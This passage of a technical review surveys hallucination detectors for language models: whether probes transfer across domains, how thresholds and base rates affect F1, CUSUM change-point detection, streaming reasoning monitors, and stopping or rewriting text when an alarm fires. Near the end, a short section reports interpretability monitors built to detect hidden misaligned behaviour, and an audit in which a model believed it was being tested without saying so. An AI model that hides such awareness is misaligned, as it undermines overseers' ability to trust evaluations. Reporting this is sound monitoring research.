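| Code | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.59 |

Detectors average 0.783 when trained and tested on the same dataset and 0.563 when tested on a different one. The gap is at least 0.16 for every model. Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that hallucination has no universal signature in the neurons and that each domain needs its own detector.

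The datasets differ in much more than subject, though. Only the trivia questions require the model to produce a fact from memory. In the other five datasets, it picks one of a few given answers, such as "positive" or "negative" for a news item. A wrong choice has little in common with an invented date of birth. The classifiers transferred best between law and science, which Vaddi and Vaddi attribute to similar logical reasoning. But both datasets are multiple-choice tests, so the classifiers may have transferred because of the shared format.

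The format could even explain why some classifiers did much worse than guessing. On one model, a classifier trained on code had an AUC of 0.21 on moral judgments. Vaddi and Vaddi take this to mean that the same neurons signal errors in one domain and correct answers in the other. A simpler possible explanation is that the model answers "yes" too often on code questions and "no" too often on moral ones. A classifier that only recognizes "yes" would then help detect errors on code but tend to flag correct answers on moral questions.

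The classifiers may also have overfit, since they chose among more than 300,000 neurons using at most 1,000 questions per dataset. Some test sets had as few as 26 items. When Vaddi and Vaddi retrained a classifier on the same data with a different random seed, the two sets of chosen neurons had an average overlap (shared neurons divided by all neurons in either set) of only 0.47. Finding different neurons in different domains is therefore weak evidence that the mechanisms differ. Switching off the chosen neurons also changed the rate of wrong answers by less than 0.2 percentage points. These classifiers clearly don't transfer, but a probe that reads the whole hidden state and learns from many subjects might.

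### Errors that come with confidence

Errors can differ in kind within a single subject. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, sort them by whether the model knows the right answer and how certain it is of the wrong one. They counted a fact as known if the model answered correctly in all six attempts. When they asked about the known facts again with differently worded prompts, the models got 4% to 14% of them wrong. For example, Llama-3.1-8B named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but switched to the arctic fox when the prompt asked for truthful and accurate responses.

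Simhi and colleagues trained linear probes to tell such errors from correct answers under one type of prompt, such as instructions to be truthful, and tested them under other types. On Llama-3.1-8B, performance fell by less than 5%, even though the different prompts caused errors on largely different questions. This suggests the signal doesn't depend on the prompt's wording. But the subjects and the kind of error were the same in training and testing.

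One study looked separately at errors that a model made with high certainty despite knowing the answer. General methods for preventing hallucinations failed more often on these errors than on others, and a probe trained specifically on them did 1% to 5% better. A detector may therefore need training examples of each kind of error as well as each subject.

A model can also be certain because it has learned a misleading association. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) studied this in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, using 20,000 invented people with six attributes each, including birth date, birth city and university. A person's surname determined the associated attribute with probability ρ, much as a name ending in "-kov" suggests a Russian birthplace. Otherwise, the attribute was random. They trained small models on half of these people and held out others for testing.

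This is a problem for uncertainty scores because it lowers the entropy of guesses. Suppose a model must predict where an unfamiliar person was born, and there are 20 equally common cities. If surnames carry no information, each city has a probability of 0.05, and the entropy is log 20, or 3.0. If ρ is 0.9, the city linked to the surname has a probability of 0.905, and the entropy falls to 0.59. The entropy for a memorized birthplace is near zero, so the second guess is much harder to distinguish from real knowledge, even though it is based only on the surname.

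Wang and colleagues tested perplexity, two forms of entropy, an attention score and linear probes. Some worked well at ρ = 0, but all got worse as ρ increased, and most failed at 0.9. The same happened when they trained SmolLM2, an existing model with 1.7 billion parameters, on the invented facts. Training the models to answer "I don't know" about unfamiliar people also worked less well with strong associations, and larger models did no better.

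For real facts, nobody can set ρ, so Wang and colleagues estimated the strength of the association from Wikipedia. They took the entities in a question and in the model's most frequent answer, and computed

J = articles that mention both / articles that mention either

On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, models including GPT-5 were more confident and more consistent when J was high. For two open models, every detector, including the linear probes, did worse as J increased. Most detectors were barely better than guessing on the 20% of questions with the highest J.

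One would expect this if detectors react to unfamiliar combinations of names. An obscure person with an unlikely employer would raise the score, while a famous scientist at the wrong famous university would not. However, J is also high when two things really belong together, so it doesn't measure only misleading association. Wrong answers with a high J may be harder to catch simply because they are closer to the truth. All of these answers were short. Wang and colleagues didn't test a probe trained on thousands of labelled long answers, and those answers might have included enough confident errors for the probe to learn from.

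### When errors become rarer

A detector can fail in a new domain if its threshold doesn't transfer, even if its ranking does. In *HalluScan*, Cherif (2026) applied six detection methods to short answers from four small models. The models got 93% of the answers wrong on TruthfulQA, 74% on Natural Questions (real search queries), and 2.5% on ARC-Challenge (a multiple-choice science test). For each method, Cherif chose the threshold with the best F1 on one dataset and applied it to all three.

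The table gives the average F1. The last row, added for comparison, shows the F1 of flagging every answer, which is 2π / (1 + π), where π is the share of answers that are wrong.

| Threshold chosen on | ARC-Challenge | Natural Questions | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Natural Questions | 0.06 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.06 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| None, flag everything | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

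Thresholds transferred between Natural Questions and TruthfulQA score high because the models are often wrong, and flagging every answer scores even higher. The same thresholds are almost useless on ARC-Challenge.

F1 falls when errors are rarer, even if the detector's recall and false positive rate stay the same. A detector with 70% recall and a 10% false positive rate has an F1 of 0.81 when 74% of answers are wrong and 0.25 when 2.5% are. A drop in F1 on a new subject therefore doesn't show that the detector can no longer tell wrong answers from correct ones.

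Cherif's measurements are rough. Each dataset has only 50 questions, the models have 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, and they gave only five wrong answers in total on ARC-Challenge. Three of the six methods also had to have their scores reversed because they gave correct answers higher hallucination scores than wrong ones. Cherif attributes this reversal in semantic entropy to small models often repeating the same misconception when they are wrong but phrasing correct answers in different ways. This is another case of a detector failing on confident errors.

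### One shared direction or a sum of separate ones?

A probe that fails in a new domain may not have learned a general signal that exists. If a subject-specific cue and a general signal both separate the training examples, nothing in training favors the general one.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* tests this possibility, mainly on Llama-3.3-70B. The researchers trained linear probes on true and false statements of five types: definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds and moral judgments. Probes trained on one type worked well on the other four, but had AUCs of only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies and on statements made under an instruction to be dishonest, where a true statement counts as the lie. However, one probe trained on all the domains together did well on all of them.

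The researchers conclude that both general and domain-specific directions exist, and that failed transfer between two domains doesn't rule out a general one. The logic is sound, but a probe's success on all its training domains is weaker evidence of a general direction than it seems. Suppose errors in medicine show up only in the first number of a hidden state and errors in law only in the second, while the other number stays at zero. A probe trained on medicine uses only the first number and is no better than guessing on law. A probe trained on both adds the two numbers and works perfectly on both. It would still fail on finance if errors there show up in a third number.

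A hidden state contains thousands of numbers, enough to hold a sum of separate cues. The researchers consider it possible that the general directions are combinations of specific ones. In an experiment on Llama-3.1-8B, adding most of the specific directions to the model's computation made correct answers slightly more likely relative to wrong ones, while adding the general direction made them slightly less likely. This is consistent with the model not using the general direction.

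A better test is to leave a domain out of the joint training. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* cites an example from *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024). Probes trained on a single dataset lost about 25% of their accuracy on new ones, while probes trained on more than 40 datasets transferred robustly to other tasks. This is evidence for a shared signal, or at least for cues common to many tasks.

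The researchers also looked for a way to predict which probes transfer. They compared the weights a and b of two probes using

similarity = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa · bᵀΣb)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states in the test domain. This similarity explained 98% of the variation in AUC between pairs of domains, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. The result is less remarkable than it sounds, because the formula is equal to the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If one probe is nearly perfect in its own domain and another gives almost the same scores there, the other must do well too. Computing the similarity also requires a probe trained on the new domain, so it can't tell a company in advance whether its detector will work there.

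These experiments score whole statements, most of which the researchers supplied. They show how a model represents statements that it can mostly classify as true or false. An invented citation in a long answer differs because the model may have no information about whether the paper exists.

### SpikeScore: asking follow-up questions

In *Beyond In-Domain Detection*, Deng, Fang and colleagues (2026) try to make detection transfer without labels from the new domain. They observed that a model is more likely to contradict itself in a longer conversation if its original answer was wrong. Their method, SpikeScore, measures how abruptly a detector's score changes from one turn to the next.

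After the model has answered, a program asks follow-up questions until the conversation has 20 turns. The SAPLMA probe gives each response a score sₖ. The method then computes

SpikeScore = max |sₖ₊₁ − 2sₖ + sₖ₋₁|, over all turns k with a turn on either side

The value is 1.0 if three successive scores are 0.3, 0.8 and 0.3, and 0 if they rise steadily from 0.3 to 0.4 to 0.5. The level of the scores doesn't matter, so a probe that rates everything in a new domain 0.2 too high would give the same value.

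Deng and colleagues trained SAPLMA on each of six datasets in turn and tested it on the other five. The table gives average AUCs.

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA alone | 0.569 | 0.576 |
| Perplexity alone | 0.595 | 0.643 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.621 | 0.670 |
| ICR Probe | 0.746 | 0.744 |
| SpikeScore with perplexity | 0.679 | 0.716 |
| SpikeScore with SAPLMA | 0.747 | 0.786 |

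SAPLMA alone does worse than perplexity, which needs no training, so this experiment confirms that a probe trained on one dataset can fail on others. The follow-up questions improve both methods, but they help SAPLMA much more. On the smaller model, SpikeScore is no better than ICR Probe, which Deng and colleagues also class as specialized for transfer.

They also derive a lower bound of 0.775 on the chance that a wrong answer gets a higher SpikeScore than a correct one. The derivation assumes that the averages and variances they measured on their six datasets hold in other domains, which is what needs to be shown. Even on these datasets, the measured AUC for Llama-3.1-8B was slightly below 0.775 with three of the six training sets.

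SpikeScore can't run while the answer is being written, because the follow-up conversation starts only when the answer is complete. Performance levels off after 15 to 20 turns, so shorter conversations would reduce accuracy. The method also gives one score per answer and can't identify which words are wrong. In a long biography with one wrong date, the follow-up questions might never cover the date.

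### Why the studies disagree

Breadth of training data probably explains much of the disagreement. On Llama-3.1-8B, SAPLMA trained on TriviaQA averaged an AUC of 0.61 on five other datasets. Obeso and colleagues' linear probe, trained on answers about law, medicine, history and many other subjects, had an AUC of 0.845 on MATH, one of those five. The scoring rules differ, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. But the gap is consistent with the result from 40 datasets and with the finding that probes transfer better from long answers to trivia than the reverse.

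A change of domain can also mean very different things. Moving from LongFact to HealthBench changes the type of question, but the model still writes a long factual answer. Moving from trivia to financial sentiment changes the task itself, along with the format of the answer and what counts as an error. Vaddi and Vaddi's negative result therefore doesn't rule out good transfer from history to medicine, and the good result on HealthBench is no reason to expect a probe to work on code.

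A probe may learn more general signals from labels on single entities than from labels on whole answers. With whole-answer labels, a classifier can use anything that differs between right and wrong answers, such as their length or the chosen option. A long answer mixes true and false details that share its subject, style and length, so a probe has to use differences between the details themselves. It could still rely on how rare a detail is, and errors in how real entities are connected may leave no clear trace on any single entity.

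Finally, a study that reports AUC can find good transfer where one that uses a fixed threshold finds almost none, even with the same detector and answers.

### What a decisive test would hold constant

To settle the dispute, an experiment would have to vary only the subject. One model could write answers of similar length on ten subjects, using the same style of prompt. People would label the test entities after a thorough search, since wrong labels could make some subjects look harder than they are. The researchers would train one probe on nine subjects and another on the tenth, with the same number of labelled entities for each, and then test both on the tenth subject's test entities.

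Every test set would need the same share of false entities, and those entities would need to be equally rare across sets. Each invented detail about a little-known person would be paired with a true detail about someone equally obscure. On such pairs, a probe that only recognizes rare names would have an AUC close to 0.5, whereas one that detects a broad signal of correctness would keep most of its AUC. As the number of training subjects grows from one to nine, the AUC of the broader probe should also approach that of the probe trained on the tenth subject.

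The same design can test transfer between kinds of error. Within one subject, researchers could train a probe on wrong names and dates, then test it separately on false relations between real entities, faulty calculations and errors that the model makes with high confidence. They should report the AUC along with recall and false positives at the threshold chosen on the training data. If the AUC holds steady but recall or false positives get worse, a small labelled sample from the new domain might be enough to reset the threshold. If the AUC also drops to 0.5, the probe needs new training data.

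## How fast detectors react and how often they raise false alarms

A detector with a high AUC may still work poorly as a monitor while a model is writing. AUC ignores the order of the tokens, so it can be the same whether a detector flags the first half of a false passage or only the second. It also doesn't show how many correct details the detector would flag in one long answer. A real-time monitor needs to raise an alarm soon after an error begins and avoid false alarms over hundreds of correct tokens, without slowing the model much.

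### The start of an error as a change point

Statisticians have long studied a similar problem in quality control. A machine's measurements follow one distribution until it develops a fault at an unknown time, then follow another. An inspector wants to notice the change quickly without often stopping a healthy machine. Itkin applies this theory, called quickest change detection, to hallucinations. The change point θ is the position of the first hallucinated token in an answer, and the alarm goes off at position τ, so the delay is τ − θ. False alarms are measured by the average number of faithful tokens between them.

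The human-marked hallucinations in RAGTruth start rarely but tend to persist. Only 0.44% of faithful tokens come directly before a hallucinated one, while 90.7% of hallucinated tokens come directly before another. A hallucination therefore lasts 1 / (1 − 0.907), or about 11 tokens, on average.

A detector with a false-alarm rate of 1% per token would raise more than one false alarm, on average, in an error-free answer of 125 tokens, which is about the average length of RAGTruth's test answers. To raise false alarms in only one of every hundred such answers, it would need a rate of roughly one per 10,000 tokens.

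### Adding up evidence with CUSUM

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is the standard method for detecting such a change. It keeps a running total of the evidence that an error has begun:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + ℓₜ), where ℓₜ = log(p₁(Xₜ) / p₀(Xₜ))

Xₜ stands for the measured features of token t, and p₁ and p₀ give the probability of those features among hallucinated and faithful tokens, respectively. If the features are twice as common among hallucinated tokens as among faithful ones, ℓₜ is log 2, or 0.69, and if they are half as common, it is −0.69. The detector raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold h.

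Suppose an error begins at the fifth token and h is 3:

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence ℓ | −1.2 | 0.9 | −1.5 | −0.8 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 1.9 |
| Total S | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 3.9 |

The alarm goes off at token 7, a delay of two tokens. No single token has evidence of 3 or more, so a detector that applied this threshold to each token separately would miss the error. The total never falls below zero, so faithful text can't build up a negative total that a later error would have to cancel. Without that rule, the total at token 7 would be only 1.3.

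The threshold h sets the trade-off between speed and false alarms. At h = 0.8, the alarm would go off at token 2, before the error begins. At h = 4, it would not yet have gone off at token 7.

### The lower bound on delay

How fast a detector can react depends on how much evidence each token provides. Let D be the average of ℓ over hallucinated tokens, which is the KL divergence between the two distributions. To average one false alarm per γ faithful tokens, CUSUM needs a threshold of about log γ. It then takes about

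log γ / D

hallucinated tokens to reach the threshold. The statistician Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that, as false alarms become very rare, no method can do better than this.

Itkin measured 33 features per token, including statistics of the text, the writing model's log-probabilities and a second model's judgments of whether one text supports another, and estimated D at 3.5. For one false alarm per 100 tokens, the bound is ln(100) / 3.5, or 1.3 tokens. Another way of estimating D gave a bound of 1.6 tokens. With D at 3.5, reducing false alarms to one per 10,000 tokens would only double the bound, to 2.6 tokens, because the bound grows with the logarithm of the number of tokens per false alarm.

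The formula treats the features of successive tokens as independent, and Itkin notes that the dependence between them makes the bound too optimistic. The formula also assumes that the error continues until the alarm, but a wrong year may be only two tokens long, so the evidence can run out before the total reaches the threshold. The bound applies only to these 33 features, and a detector that reads hidden states would have a different bound.

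### A learned CUSUM on RAGTruth

CUSUM requires p₀ and p₁, which nobody knows for 33 related features. When Itkin approximated them with a separate normal distribution for each feature, the delay was about 41 tokens. The alternative is to learn the evidence from labelled tokens. A recurrent network, which reads from left to right and carries a memory from token to token, estimates the probability p̂ₜ that token t is hallucinated. The total is then

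Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + log(p̂ₜ / (1 − p̂ₜ)) − k)

The constant k is halfway between the network's average log-odds for faithful tokens and its average for hallucinated ones, so on average a faithful token lowers the total and a hallucinated token raises it.

The test set had 2,700 answers, 943 of which contained a hallucination. Itkin set every detector's threshold to give one false alarm per 100 faithful tokens.

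| Detector | Average delay when it catches the error | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier, each token separately | 30.8 tokens | 31% |
| Decision trees, each token separately | 17.9 tokens | 40% |
| Recurrent network, simple threshold | 13.4 tokens | 30% |
| Recurrent network with CUSUM | 11.5 tokens | 24% |

The learned CUSUM reacts fastest, but its delay is still about nine times the bound and slightly longer than an average hallucinated span. Most of its advantage over the linear classifier comes from better scores for single tokens. Replacing the linear classifier with decision trees shortened the delay by 12.9 tokens, and adding up the trees' scores with CUSUM shortened it by another 4.5. The recurrent network's memory shortened it by a further 1.9, which could be due to chance.

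Ranking detectors by speed also favors those that catch fewer errors, because the average delay includes only the errors each detector catches. When Itkin included missed errors, counting each one's delay to the end of the answer, the average was 56 to 66 tokens.

The low share of caught errors is hard to interpret because an alarm at any point after the error begins counts as a catch, even if the false passage has already ended, while an earlier alarm makes the answer count as a miss. If an error begins 50 tokens into a 125-token answer, a detector that raises alarms at random about once every 100 tokens would catch it 32% of the time, with an average delay of 32 tokens. The linear classifier's results are almost the same. The shorter delays of the other detectors are better evidence that they react to the error itself.

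The learned CUSUM caught only 19% of errors when Itkin allowed one false alarm per 50 tokens, but 32% at one per 200. A stricter threshold normally lowers recall, but under this scoring rule it raised recall because early false alarms used up the detector's only chance less often.

Itkin found that the learned CUSUM stays far from the bound partly because its scores supply only 0.78 units of evidence per hallucinated token, compared with the 3.5 in the features. By the same formula, that alone raises the expected delay to 5.9 tokens. Rescaling the scores can't shorten the delay, because the threshold has to change by the same factor. Adding a feature based on five newly sampled answers didn't help either. The features separate hallucinated tokens from the rest partly through how much they vary, but a running total of scores mostly picks up shifts in their average. Itkin suggests that signals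 from hidden states might work better.

### PoP: an alarm after about one token

*Prediction of Prediction (PoP)* (Badu, 2026) reports a much shorter delay for a detector that does read hidden states. The detector measures how much a token's hidden state changes direction from each layer to the next. A small network combines these changes with a summary of all layers and the difference from the previous token, then returns a probability of hallucination. With the threshold at 0.70, the alarm came 1.2 ± 0.4 tokens after the error began. For hallucinated entity spans, token-level precision was 71.8% and recall was 68.4%. Stopping at the alarm would have avoided an average of 18.4 further tokens in hallucinated answers.

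This result isn't comparable with Itkin's delays, because Badu gives no false-alarm rate per token or per answer, and any detector can react faster with a lower threshold. PoP also missed nearly a third of the hallucinated tokens, so an average delay of 1.2 tokens with so little variation presumably covers only the errors it caught.

PoP did much less well at judging whole answers. On TruthfulQA its AUC was 0.755, compared with 0.741 for semantic entropy computed from five answers. Badu held out only about 120 of the 817 questions (15%) for testing, so a difference that small could easily be chance. PoP needs to be tested on long answers, with delay and false alarms reported together, before anyone uses it as a monitor.

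### When a chain of reasoning has gone wrong

In a long chain of reasoning, one error can lead to wrong results in many later steps that contain no new mistake. For example, if a model misreads 12 as 21 and then doubles 21 to get 42, the doubling is valid but the reasoning so far is unsound. The reasoning becomes sound again if the model later corrects the misreading and recalculates.

*Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) uses two scores. The step score estimates whether the current sentence introduces an error, and the prefix score estimates whether the reasoning so far depends on an error. Probes compute both scores from the model's hidden states, averaged over the current sentence with more weight on later tokens. The prefix probe also takes the step score as input. Training penalizes a prefix score that stays low when the step score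 is high, but the prefix score can fall again after a correction.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled more than 200,000 steps for these experiments. The table gives the AUC for each score. The last column shows how well the prefix score at the end of the chain predicts whether the final answer is wrong.

| Model | Step score | Prefix score, all steps | Prefix score, final step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
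| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.92 |

The step scores are good for all three models, but predictions about the final answer are much weaker for Llama. The prefix probe correctly classified 78% of Llama's final answers, but about 73% of Llama's final answers were wrong, so always predicting "wrong" would have done nearly as well. The step labels also draw on hindsight, because Claude had access to whether the final answer was correct when it judged each earlier step, and a streaming detector does not.

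Early errors were the hardest to catch. On Llama, the step probe found about a third of the errors in the first third of a chain and over 80% of those in the last third, with precision of about 0.75 throughout. This is a drawback for a monitor, since an early alarm would prevent the most wasted work. Lu and colleagues attribute the pattern partly to errors being rarer near the start and partly to weaker evidence there.

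They also measure reaction time directly. Detection lag is the number of steps from the first bad prefix until the prefix score passes 0.5, and the immediate capture rate is the share of faulty chains with a lag of zero. False-positive length is how long a run of false alarms lasts. A simpler probe that averages all hidden states so far nearly matched their method's AUC over all steps but did much worse on these timing measures.

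In the paper's examples, the prefix score rises quickly after an error but falls only after several correct steps. A user who relied on it would keep seeing a warning for some time after the model had fixed its mistake. A program that stopped the model at the first wrong step would cut off even chains that were about to recover.

### False alarms in one long answer

False alarms add up in ordinary factual answers too. Take an answer with 63 entities, of which 16 are false, and a detector with 72% recall at a 10% false positive rate, about what the LoRA probe achieved on Llama-3.3-70B. The expected result is:

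| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 16 false entities | 11.5 | 4.5 |
| 47 correct entities | 4.7 | 42.3 |

The detector catches 11 or 12 of the false entities and wrongly flags about five correct ones. If the false alarms are independent, the chance of having none is

0.9⁴⁷ = 0.007

or less than 1%. In practice they may cluster, for example in answers about obscure subjects. If they all fell in half of the answers, the other half would have none, but the average number of false alarms would stay the same.

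The probe is accurate enough for highlighting. Instead of checking all 63 entities in the answer, a reader could start with the 16 or so highlighted ones, about 70% of which are false. A missing highlight is less informative, since about one in ten of the unhighlighted entities would still be false, compared with one in four overall.

Stopping the model at the first alarm would work badly. If the false entities are spread evenly among the correct ones, the first alarm is false 29% of the time. In an answer with 63 entities and no errors, the detector would almost certainly stop the model, and more likely than not within the first seven entities. For the answer with 47 correct entities to have a 50% chance of no false alarm, the false positive rate would have to drop to about 1.5%. For a 90% chance, it would have to drop to about 0.2%. Recall would then be lower than 72%, but the published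 figure is for a 10% false positive rate, so we can't tell how much lower.

The real number of false alarms could also be higher than five, because some true entities are labeled "hallucinated" and the false positive rate leaves out the words between entities.

Obeso and colleagues also consider their probes too unreliable for production use. A system could respond to an alarm with something milder than stopping generation, such as looking up the doubtful detail, so that a false alarm causes only a short delay.

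### Running costs

Computation is a smaller obstacle than false alarms, at least for simple probes. The table gives rough estimates, based on model sizes, for Llama-3.3-70B generating the same 63-entity answer.

| Method | Extra work | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | One weighted sum per token | 8,192 multiplications, compared with about 70 billion by the model |
| LoRA probe | Small added matrices in the same pass | About 1% more computation |
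| Observer model with 8 billion parameters | A second model reads every token | About 11% more computation, plus memory for the second model |
| Semantic entropy | Ten continuations per entity | About 6,300 extra tokens and 2,835 comparisons of meaning |

The estimate for semantic entropy assumes that each entity is five tokens long and each continuation is ten. Together, the continuations could be several times as long as the answer.

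A company could keep a LoRA probe from changing the answer by using the original model to generate text and the adapted copy only to check it along the way, but this would roughly double the computation.

Badu measured similar differences on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The model took 24.1 milliseconds per token without a detector and 24.4 with PoP. Checking the text with a separate model raised this to 48.2 milliseconds, and computing semantic entropy from five full answers raised it to 120.5. PoP needs the hidden states of every layer, which took another 18 megabytes of memory.

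Larger streaming detectors can also add little running time. *ROM* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a detector with about 20 million parameters that reads a model's late-layer hidden states and keeps a memory of the text so far. It added less than 0.5% to the time of each generation step on the two models where this was measured. ROM detects when a reasoning model has solved a problem and starts repeating itself, so the result is evidence about running time, not about hallucination detection. Reading a model's internals can take longer, as the slowdown with InnerExpert shows.

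### What companies have documented about deployment

The results for PoP, the learned CUSUM and the LongFact probes all come from experiments, not deployed products. The nearest documented case of production monitoring is at Anthropic, and it has a different purpose. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes the company's interpretability team turning towards safety work that could help within 6 to 18 months, including detecting misaligned behavior that a model doesn't reveal in its output or written reasoning. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text now underlie some of Anthropic's production monitors, although the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

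*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one tool of this kind. One copy of a language model describes a hidden state in words, and another tries to reconstruct the hidden state from that description. Training rewards both copies for an accurate reconstruction. Anthropic used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't state this in its output.

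These tools produce descriptions for an investigator to interpret, not a score for each token, so they are not hallucination probes. Anthropic's monitors are evidence that a company can read hidden states in production, but they don't indicate how often a probe for invented names or dates would raise a false alarm there.

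## Stopping, regenerating or correcting text when a detector fires

Once a detector flags a passage, a program can stop the answer, look up the doubtful detail, have the model rewrite the passage, or insert a correction. The harm from a false alarm depends on the response. If the detector flags a correct date, looking it up takes a few seconds, stopping there loses the rest of the answer, and changing the date puts an error into the text.

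When stopping, regenerating or correcting text reduces false statements, the reason is often unclear. The detector may have found errors that the model then repaired, or the interruptions may have made the model more cautious throughout the answer. If the model only became more cautious, a much simpler method might work as well.

### Stopping the answer

Obeso and colleagues tested the simplest intervention on SimpleQA's short questions, using LoRA probes trained with the KL penalty. If any token's score passed a threshold, the program stopped the model and replaced its answer with a statement such as "I don't know".

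Without monitoring, Llama-3.3-70B attempted 76.1% of the questions and got 27.9% of those right. With monitoring, it attempted 19.1% and got 50.4% right. For every 1,000 questions, this means:

| | Without monitoring | With monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted | 761 | 191 |
| Correct | 212 | 96 |
| Wrong | 549 | 95 |

Wrong answers fell by 83% and correct ones by 55%. Stopping three quarters of the answers at random would have left the accuracy at 27.9%, so the probe distinguishes wrong answers from correct ones. Monitoring avoids 454 wrong answers but loses 116 correct ones, so it is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does at least about a quarter as much harm as a correct one does good (116 / 454 = 0.26). If the two count equally, the monitored model's 96 correct answers minus its 95 wrong ones give a balance of 1, hardly better than the 0 it would get by never answering. Obeso and colleagues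 consider the loss of about half the correct answers impractical.

This test says little about long answers, because a SimpleQA answer contains one detail, and stopping it loses only that detail. Prasad and colleagues had the open model Gemma 3 12B write long answers to the LongFact++ prompts. On average, an answer contained about 64 checkable entities, of which 17.5 were false. If the false ones are spread at random, the average number of correct entities before the first false one is

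46 / (17.5 + 1) = 2.5

Even a perfect detector that stopped the model at the first error would leave the reader with two or three of the 46 correct details.

### Looking for evidence

A program can also pause generation to search for information. In FLARE, a 2023 method, the model drafts the next sentence, and the program keeps it if the model gave every token a probability above a threshold. Otherwise, the program uses the draft as a search query, and the model rewrites the sentence with the retrieved documents in its prompt. The query can leave out low-probability words, since an invented name could bring up the wrong documents.

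*A Stitch in Time Saves Nine*, also from 2023, works on individual names and key terms. After each sentence, the program picks out the terms with low probabilities, searches the web to check them, and has the model repair the sentence if the evidence contradicts it. The model writes the next sentence only after this step, so it can't build on the error.

The weak point of both methods is the alarm, since token probabilities miss confident errors. A trained probe might be a better trigger.

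In programming, running the code can take the place of a search. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Uncertainty Signals Help?*, used this to separate noticing a mistake from finding where it began, which a hallucination detector usually has to do at once. In their system, a model writes a program line by line, and after each line the system checks the syntax and runs the task's test cases. If a check fails, the system goes back to the line named in the error message and the model continues from there.

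An error message can point to the wrong place, though, because a mistake may cause a failure only several lines later. If the same place keeps failing, the system goes back to the statement containing the token with the highest entropy. It also multiplies the failed continuation's weight by 0.9 to make it slightly less likely.

Wu and colleagues compared three strategies on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming tasks, using CodeLlama-7B and at most 1,536 tokens per task:

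| Strategy after a failure | Tasks solved | Average tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| Start again from the beginning | 23.2% | 1,224 |
| Go back to the reported error | 32.3% | 935 |
| Go back to the reported error or the most uncertain statement | 41.5% | 644 |

Rolling back works better than starting again because it keeps the lines that have already passed. In a separate experiment on the same tasks, the model solved 23% without any intervention, 27% when uncertainty guided the rollback, 33% when error messages did, and 39% with both. A reliable sign of an error therefore helps more than an uncertainty score, which is mainly useful for choosing how far back to go. On harder competition problems, the full method raised the share solved from 2.2% to 4.4%, but only from two problems to four.

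A biography comes with no test cases. Unless the program searches for evidence, the detector has to supply both the alarm and the location.

### Choosing among candidate continuations

Chuang and colleagues used their lookback-ratio classifier for generation as well as detection. The model samples several candidates for the next few tokens, the classifier scores each one by how the model divides its attention between the source and its own text, and the program keeps the best-scoring candidate. This method needs no threshold. A classifier mistake only makes the program choose a worse candidate, but the method can't remove a false detail that appears in every candidate.

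Zhu, Rong and Luo (2026), in *Token-Guard*, combine selection with rewriting. At each step, the model proposes several tokens, and the program gives each one the score

F = 0.6 · cos(h, h̄) + 0.4 · P

where h is the candidate's hidden state, h̄ is the average hidden state of the tokens accepted so far, and P is the candidate's probability. A high score means that the token seems reliable, and the program rejects candidates below 0.4.

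The program groups consecutive accepted tokens into segments and scores each segment. Half of the score comes from the token scores, 30% from how smoothly the hidden states change from one token to the next, and 20% from how similar the segment is to the input. The program keeps segments that score at least 0.75 and discards those below 0.55. For a segment in between, the model rewrites the lowest-scoring token and its two neighbors, up to three times. The program then combines the segments into complete answers and checks their overall consistency. If no answer passes, it returns "cannot answer".

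Zhu and colleagues tested Token-Guard on questions about supplied texts, including financial reports, medical papers and news about American football. They scored each answer by its word overlap with a reference answer, measured as F1. On Llama-3.1-8B, the average F1 rose from 0.283 with ordinary decoding to 0.510 with Token-Guard, while the best competing method reached 0.347. On Qwen3-8B, the average F1 rose from 0.443 to 0.540.

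These gains are large, but they don't show that the token scores find hallucinations. The gains are in overlap with a reference answer, a measure that gives zero to both a false answer and "I don't know". Part of the improvement comes from Token-Guard's prompt, which tells the model to rely on the input and answer in a fixed format. On two of the datasets, removing the prompt lowered the average F1 from 0.562 to 0.439, and removing the token scores lowered it to 0.373.

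The formula is another reason for doubt. A candidate with a cosine similarity of at least 0.67 passes the 0.4 threshold however improbable it is, because the similarity term alone contributes 0.6 · 0.67 ≈ 0.4. A wrong year probably resembles the preceding text about as much as the right year does, so the similarity term does little to distinguish them.

### Going back and banning a word

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucinations Leave a Grounding Signature*, rewrite text only where a detector raises an alarm. Their method is for models that describe images, which sometimes mention objects that aren't there, such as a fork on an empty table. It works in four steps:

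1. The model writes until it has completed the name of an object.
2. A linear classifier estimates the risk that the image doesn't contain the object.
3. If the risk is above a threshold, the program deletes the name and restores the model's stored computations from just before it.
4. The program bans the name and its synonyms, and the model continues from that point.

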